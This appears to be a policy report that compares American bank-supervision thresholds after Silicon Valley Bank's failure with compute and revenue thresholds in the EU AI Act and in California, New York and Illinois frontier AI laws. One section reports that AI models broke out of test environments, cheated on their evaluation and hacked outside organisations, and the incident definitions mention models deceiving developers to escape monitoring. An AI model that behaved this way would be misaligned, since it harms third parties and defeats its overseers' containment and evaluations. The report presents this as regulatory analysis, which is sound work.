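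American law requires supervisors to act early in some cases, but the triggers depend on a bank's capital. SVB's reported capital was comfortably above the minimum, so the triggers never applied. GAO found that regulators had considered adding other triggers but had not. In a later review, according to Banking Dive, GAO found that the Federal Reserve also had no enforceable rule on corporate governance, and that this gap "may have contributed to delays". Supervisors could call SVB's board ineffective but could not cite a specific requirement it had broken.

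Rosengren and Comati (2026) argue that the fault is more general. In their view, SVB's poor risk management was long-standing, and American supervisors tend to act forcefully once risks have produced losses, not when a bank takes them on. Changing the thresholds would not remove this difficulty, which an official at the Office of Thrift Supervision had also described in the case of Washington Mutual.

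### Would the older rules have saved the bank?

The liquidity ratio provides the most precise test. The Federal Reserve estimated that SVB would have been at about 91% of the full requirement in December 2022, or $8 billion short, and at 83% in February 2023, or $14 billion short. Those figures imply that the rule assumed net outflows of roughly $80 billion to $90 billion over 30 days. SVB faced outflows of more than $140 billion in two days, so meeting the ratio exactly would not have been enough to pay everyone.

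The ratio could still have helped before the run. SVB would have fallen below 100% in March 2022 and reached 73% that September, and would have had to publish the figures quarterly. The rule also limits how much many mortgage bonds count toward the ratio, so SVB might have held more cash and fewer of those bonds. But this depends on SVB having at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. Below that threshold, a bank of its size would have faced only a reduced ratio under the older rules, and the Federal Reserve's estimates suggest that SVB would have met a ratio of that kind.

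The capital rules would have made less difference. Deducting losses on bonds available for sale would have cut SVB's core capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the 7% it needed to pay dividends freely. The much larger losses on bonds held to maturity did not count under either set of rules. The deduction might even have encouraged SVB to classify more bonds as held to maturity.

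Critics have a strong case about the Federal Reserve's stress tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall and stay very low. Falling rates raise the value of long-dated bonds, so that test could have made SVB's portfolio look like protection against a recession. The older rules would also have required SVB to test itself against its own particular risks, which could have included rising rates. A careful bank would have learned from that exercise, but SVB's managers had already changed two models when they disliked the results.

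Other critics blame the managers. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, by the American Action Forum, accepts that both management and supervision failed but rejects Barr's emphasis on the 2018 law, pointing instead to inflation and rising interest rates. Other banks in the same tier survived under the same rules and interest rates, so these cannot explain why SVB in particular failed, though its managers' decisions can. But governments supervise banks because some managers will take excessive risks, so blaming SVB's managers does not settle whether the older rules would have restrained them.

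Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB, had also grown very fast on uninsured deposits. It had no holding company, so the enhanced standards would not have covered it even before the 2018 law raised the thresholds. Its failure shows that a bank could collapse in this way without the raised thresholds being a cause, although the panic over SVB contributed.

The best argument against the raised thresholds is that they delayed closer supervision of SVB. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve also raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, and it estimates that this change caused a delay of at least three years. The new team took about eight months to issue its liquidity findings and 17 or 18 months to downgrade the bank. An equally slow team that started in 2018 could have reached the same point by early 2020, before most of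 the deposits arrived. SVB was smaller then, so the team would have had less to find, but the bank was already exceeding its limits on interest rate risk, and Rosengren and Comati's account suggests that its weak management was already visible.

The raised thresholds therefore probably made the failure more likely, mostly by delaying scrutiny, but nobody has shown that the older rules would have prevented it. According to Barr's own report, higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

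### How regulators read the failure in 2025 and 2026

Bowman takes SVB as evidence that supervisors were examining the wrong things. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles telling supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks, and Bowman linked these principles to SVB in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*. A year later she said that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB since 2019 had required it to address its core financial risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Her claim seems defensible despite the six liquidity findings, which, judging by their titles, called for better plans, limits and tests rather than more cash.

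Starling, a consulting firm, wrote the review she commissioned. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports Starling's finding that staff knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling also disputed the earlier view that social media drove the run, finding that 96% of the related activity appeared after the failure was inevitable.

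In Bowman's summary, the tailoring requirement had not caused the "delays in supervisory action". This claim concerns only why supervisors were slow in 2022, so it could be true even if the lost requirements had left SVB weaker and the higher threshold had kept the large-bank team away until 2021. The review also cleared Randal Quarles, the vice chair who had led the changes, partly because he left the post in October 2021. His departure is weak evidence, since SVB tripled in size during his term and staff could have kept the habits they learned under him.

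Starling's independence is in dispute. Senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objected to its ties to Quarles and noted that Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules. Barr's review also had limits, since the Federal Reserve was investigating itself in a hurry. Both reviews pointed to confusion over authority between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Barr's reviewers suspected that it had slowed decisions, and Starling's second interim review made that its main explanation, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

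Examination teams must now report monthly to the head of supervision on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This should make it harder for a problem to remain in a draft for seven months. Bowman has also cut the supervision division in Washington by about 30%. She has suggested linking thresholds to GDP. If that raised the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion, a bank growing as fast as SVB did would go from the old threshold to the new one in less than eight months.

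## The EU's compute threshold for AI models

Just as American law sorts banks mainly by their assets, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts general-purpose AI models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train them. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

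### Article 51

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text, puts a model in a higher tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The legal test is therefore what the model can do, and compute only determines who has to make the argument.

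A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, this duty can arise while the developer is still planning the model, because large training runs require reserving computing resources in advance. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption with evidence of the model's capabilities, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier.

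The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, benchmark results, and the number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

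The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the extra duties in the higher tier. Developers must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission, and protect their models against theft and misuse. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the main risks: chemical, biological, and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

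### Estimating a model's compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to then adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

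| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

The first model is 10% below the threshold, and its developer would cross it by using about 11% more data. The Act counts cumulative compute, including later rounds of training and any compute used to generate artificial training data, so the first developer has only 10²⁴ FLOP left for these additions. By the same formula, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

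### What training compute measures

Training compute does well on two of Bommasani and colleagues' three tests for a threshold quantity, because developers know it early and people can easily agree on how to measure it. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Calculating compute leaves less room for argument than judging, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, criticise compute thresholds but accept that developers need clear criteria and that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty.

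Compute does worse on the third test, whether outsiders can check it. Auditors check a bank's total assets, but the Commission largely depends on developers to declare their compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to be able to verify these declarations. But compute is counted cumulatively, so a developer cannot reduce it for one reporting date, the way a bank can reduce its assets for 31 December.

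The larger problem is that compute measures what a developer puts into a model, while better data, training methods and model designs keep raising the abilities possible with the same amount of compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn conclude that the threshold will miss some high-risk models and include some low-risk ones. A bank's total assets are also a crude measure of danger, but a bank with $100 billion in assets doesn't become more dangerous each year through similar technical progress.

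The threshold also does not count computation after training. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token it generates. It might use 1,000 tokens on a hard problem or 100,000, including working that the user never sees. The longer attempt takes at least a hundred times as much computation and often gives a better answer, but the training total is the same. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that no existing compute threshold covers computation at the time of use.

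Developers can therefore build some strong models without crossing 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari still considers training compute useful as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. The Act allows for that use, since a developer can argue that its model should be left out of the tier, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. But those models enter the tier only if the Commission notices and designates them.

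### An ageing threshold

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which came from "a handful of companies". In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

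The research group Epoch AI tracks how many models have already passed the EU's compute threshold, but second-hand accounts of its figures differ. Tech Jacks Solutions had reported 12 "notable" models in April, while its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a count of more than 30 in May. Developers are unlikely to have added 18 models in a month, so the counts probably cover different sets of models. Epoch also has to estimate the compute of many models because their developers don't publish it. It is much clearer that the number is rising than what the number is.

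Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission can do this without a new law, because Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

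In October 2025 the Commission's research service published six expert reports on classifying models, one of them on compute thresholds. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

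The Commission's text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published such a list or announced any designation based on a model's capabilities. In practice, the higher tier seems to depend on the compute threshold and on what developers report.

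### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The compute threshold seems to get stricter over time, like a bank threshold fixed in dollars. Chips have become cheaper and more powerful, so more developers can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and models well behind the most advanced ones now enter the tier. Raising the threshold would remove them.

But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP today is more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2023, and developers can now match the 2023 model while staying below the threshold. The EU would therefore have to lower the threshold to keep it as strict as it was, measured by capability.

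Suppose, using invented rates, that the compute needed for a given ability halves each year while the largest training run grows fourfold. Suppose also that the threshold starts at half the size of the largest run.

| Year | Threshold that captures the same abilities | Threshold at half the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
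| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of 512, and the original figure serves neither purpose. The two candidates for indexing bank thresholds, consumer prices and GDP, both normally rise, so either would normally raise the thresholds. For compute, regulators have to choose whether to raise or lower the threshold.

The Act leaves this open. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls 10²⁵ FLOP an "initial threshold" that should change with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to capture dangerous abilities, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to capture only the leading models.

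The case for raising the threshold is stronger where society can adapt to older models, a possibility the Commission mentioned in 2024. For example, once companies have fixed the software flaws that an older model can find, that model is less of a threat to them. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that can give real help to someone making one does not become harmless when newer models can give more.

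### Could developers be bunching?

AI developers could have a reason to stop training just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, as American banks do to stay just under $10 billion in assets. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise this possibility and worry that the resulting models would be more prone to errors and bias than fully trained ones. They give no evidence that any developer has done this, and nobody seems to have published a test for whether AI models bunch just below the threshold.

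Such a test would be difficult because only a few dozen models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and outsiders have to estimate the compute of many of them. A 20% overestimate would put a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the wrong side of the threshold. Developers had also trained very few models of that size before EU lawmakers agreed on the threshold in December 2023, so there is little earlier data for comparison. Hou and Warusawitharana, by contrast, could use the assets that American banks had to report to count banks on both sides of $10 billion before and after Dodd-Frank.

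A developer near the threshold gives up less by staying below it than a bank does by staying at $9.9 billion, because 10% less compute usually makes only a small difference to a model, while the bank has to forgo growth for years. But the leading developers train far above the threshold and would have to give up their best products to drop below it. Any bunching just under the threshold is more likely among smaller developers, for whom the extra duties also cost more relative to their income.

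The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold should make avoidance less attractive, much as the Federal Reserve's discretion over banks with less than $250 billion in assets does. Developers will have less reason to worry about this power if the Commission never uses it. Researchers may eventually also be able to check whether models are bunched just below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in some American state laws.

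### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in the higher tier very broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to meet them. The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Developers can either rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance or show that they have adequate alternatives, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

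Much of the Code still consists of principles. Each developer in the higher tier writes its own safety framework, in which it explains how it will assess severe risks and when it will consider them acceptable. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers to assign people inside the company to oversee, own, monitor and independently check the risks, give those people "appropriate" resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. An official can easily check whether a document names someone for each role, but will find it much harder to establish whether that person has enough staff or whether anyone listens to them.

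The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how developers should interpret this one commitment. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist may be an early sign of the slide into box-ticking that Black described, but it also gives officials something more definite to enforce.

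Signing the Code does not fully protect a developer. The Act presumes compliance only for developers that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which is kept up to date, reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models. A developer could follow the Code in good faith and still find that the Commission reads the Act differently.

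Developers also considerably influence the standard they must meet. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that they make important decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. An official who sees only test results may not learn that the developer could reasonably have chosen a harder test.

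### The AI Office's powers and staff

The duties in the higher tier have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026), refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

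The unit that does this work is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says more than 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff are in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

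Recruiting them may take a while. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced in the summer of 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

If 36 people divided their time equally among a dozen developers, each developer would get three. The FSA had four and a half people supervising RBS in October 2007, and by 2011 it thought the bank needed 23. RBS was a much larger and more scattered organisation than any AI developer, so the comparison exaggerates the shortage. But an AI developer can release several new models a year, and the office has to keep up with each one.

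The FSA's experience also suggests that staff numbers are only part of the problem. Its supervisors met RBS often but did little analysis of the bank's assets. The AI Office can test models directly, which is closer to examining a bank's loans than to discussing its controls with managers. A small team that uses this power regularly could learn more than a large one that mostly reads safety frameworks. But testing a frontier model properly requires scarce specialists, whom the office has found hard to recruit.

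### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The office's first difficult case arose before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing.

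Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape from. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

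The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Critics want faster action. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

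The Act may not cover the two incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents took place during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research, though some lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly. Coverage may depend partly on whether the models involved were already on the market. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have little power over testing, the stage at which these models did their damage, no matter how many people it employed.

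If the Act does apply, the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. The FSA had to meet a similar requirement to bring a case over RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO. It brought none, partly because other bidders had done equally little checking. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in the same summer, so each could cite the other's failure as evidence that its own precautions were normal for the industry.

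The Commission has some advantages over the FSA. Both companies have published safety frameworks, so officials can compare what each did with what it promised. The Commission can also order a developer to take a specific measure, such as cutting off internet access during certain tests, and fine it for failing to comply. It would then have to prove only that the developer ignored the order, which is much easier than proving its original precautions were inadequate.

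## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that are much narrower than the EU's. The laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and give officials no general power to test a model or restrict its sale. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature passed a stricter RAISE Act in June 2025 but later replaced it with wording close to California's, and Illinois followed the same template.

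### Two tiers of duties

In all three laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

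Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. California and Illinois, but not New York, forbid it to punish safety staff who report dangers. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

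The table compares the laws using AGORA's unofficial copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
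| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
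| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |

The laws set fixed deadlines but leave most decisions about the safety framework to the developer. The framework must cover ten topics, including security, internal governance and the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the laws do not specify how safe a model must be. The state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives officials the kind of written standard that the FSA lacked when it considered a case over RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO. The threat of punishment also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer can also weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

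The laws define incidents narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI probably did not have to report this to California unless the models had also deceived the company in that way.

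The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion under the EU's 3% limit, but no more than $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. The state penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the law by failing to report an incident would not face them.

New York put its new office inside the agency that supervises the state's banks and funds it with fees from large frontier developers. The Office of Thrift Supervision also depended on fees. But an AI developer cannot change regulators as Countrywide did, because the New York law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state.

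### What the two thresholds catch and miss

Compute determines whether the laws apply at all, and revenue determines which tier a developer is in. Three invented companies show how this works.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with wealthy investors | 3 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Lower tier |
| Established technology company | 6 × 10²⁵ | $80 billion | None |
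| AI laboratory owned by a similar company | 3 × 10²⁶ | $80 billion | Upper tier |

The start-up has trained a model as large as the laboratory's, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. This case is realistic because investors can pay for training before a company sells much. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which investors could easily provide. The run would cost less on newer chips.

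The established company has no duties under these laws, even if better training methods make its model as capable as the start-up's. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a parent company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. But this rule applies only where one company controls another, so if a technology company owns 30% of a start-up without controlling it, its revenue does not count toward the start-up's.

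The revenue test also lags growth, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until January 2028. Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth exposed a similar delay in the American bank tiers.

Several trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told California lawmakers to regulate according to a model's risk, not the size of its developer. They quoted a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that thresholds based on company size may miss small developers of risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The warning is sound, but DeepSeek is a poor example for this law. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters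 for each token and about 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the law's compute threshold, so SB 53 would not cover V3 even without a revenue test.

Bommasani and colleagues also worried that a size threshold could cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The compute test prevents this, since a supermarket chain won't train a model with 10²⁶ operations. But California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

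No official list of covered companies exists yet. From 2027, New York and Illinois must publish the names of large frontier developers that have registered. Lawmakers and companies usually mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the total is probably a dozen or so at most. The lower tier may contain very few companies, because most of those that can afford such large training runs also have high revenue.

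### Updating the thresholds

Only the three states' legislatures can change the thresholds in these laws, but agencies can recommend changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must weigh much the same criteria that Bommasani and colleagues proposed, such as whether outsiders can verify the result. New York's and Illinois's agencies can suggest changes in annual reports, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

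In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft of that Californian policy report, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expected that a law without it would soon cover the wrong models. They suggested giving a competent agency the power to update the law, but stating the law's purpose clearly so that the agency could not extend it to ordinary chatbots. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power.

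California's law directs its department towards definitions that cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and developers with ample resources. That goal favours raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, even though older models would then leave the law's scope without becoming less dangerous. The revenue threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so it gets a little stricter every year.

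### Illinois's annual audit

California and New York require large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, but neither state has a clear way to verify that they do, as the law firm Akerman points out. From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date will have 90 days before the requirement applies.

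The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The state does not approve or license auditors, but the act requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's findings. The act does not define "financial interest", limit how many years an auditor can serve, or expressly bar the auditor from selling other services to the developer.

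Auditors check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, mainly by checking whether it wrote the required documents and kept the commitments in its framework. They must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. If a developer commits in its framework to running a certain test for biological risks before each release, the auditor can establish whether it ran the test. The act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a harder test was necessary, or whether the developer should have released the model.

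The FSA's supervisors also spent much of their time on controls at RBS while nobody examined the loans properly. A developer with a weak framework could get a good report from an audit of this kind. But officials would learn something from the audit that they cannot learn from the framework, and it could provide the evidence the attorney general needs to fine a developer for breaking its promises.

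Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. The attorney general and the responsible agency also receive a redacted copy.

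### An auditor paid by the developer

Issuers of securities also choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and before 2008 the agencies gave CDOs better ratings than their own models supported. Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still lose future fees if a developer dislikes its report. Suppose ten large frontier developers each pay $2 million a year for an audit, and one firm audits four of them. If one client leaves, the firm loses a quarter of its audit income, and only six other developers could replace that client. Rating agencies similarly depended on the few firms that arranged CDOs.

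Developers may have few auditors to choose from. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. An auditor with few rivals can be strict, as long as a developer cannot easily replace it. As more firms enter the business, developers could look for a lenient one.

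A favorable audit is also worth less to a developer than a AAA rating was to the seller of a CDO. The rating let banks that bought the CDO hold less capital, but an Illinois audit doesn't lower any other requirement. Auditors also have narrower questions to answer. They can establish whether a developer ran a promised test more easily than a rating agency could predict how a pool of mortgages would perform in a recession.

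But bad audits may be harder to discover than bad CDO ratings. Defaults eventually exposed the ratings, whereas a developer could ignore its framework for years without a visible accident, and the public would see only redacted reports. The act penalizes developers but not auditors who do poor work, so an auditor's main reason to be careful would be its reputation in a very new business.

### How the bills became weaker

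Lawmakers in California and New York had considered similar audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that sponsors added an audit requirement to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. It also describes "fierce opposition" to the requirement in New York, where it was dropped from the RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the New York removal to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

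The California Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They removed audits and the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the definition of an incident, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal risks confidential. New York's maximum penalties also fell by 90% between the original bill and the final law, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

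The committee's list is good evidence that industry influenced the bill, although it does not show which company asked for which change. It is weaker evidence that the changes harmed the public, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires. The earlier draft was not necessarily better for the public, and some objections may have been reasonable. For example, the trade associations said that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days.

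Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. In its letter, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed, and would stop developers from cutting back on safety to compete. Both claims may be true. A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that requires one, and the law prevents rivals from saving money by not having one.

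In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, including its audits, while most of the rest of the technology lobby opposed it. The bill still passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the shield. Anthropic also backed an even stricter bill with added protections for children, Capitol News Illinois reports.

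### Money and ideas

The AI industry also spent money on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose a patchwork of state AI laws. That November, it chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

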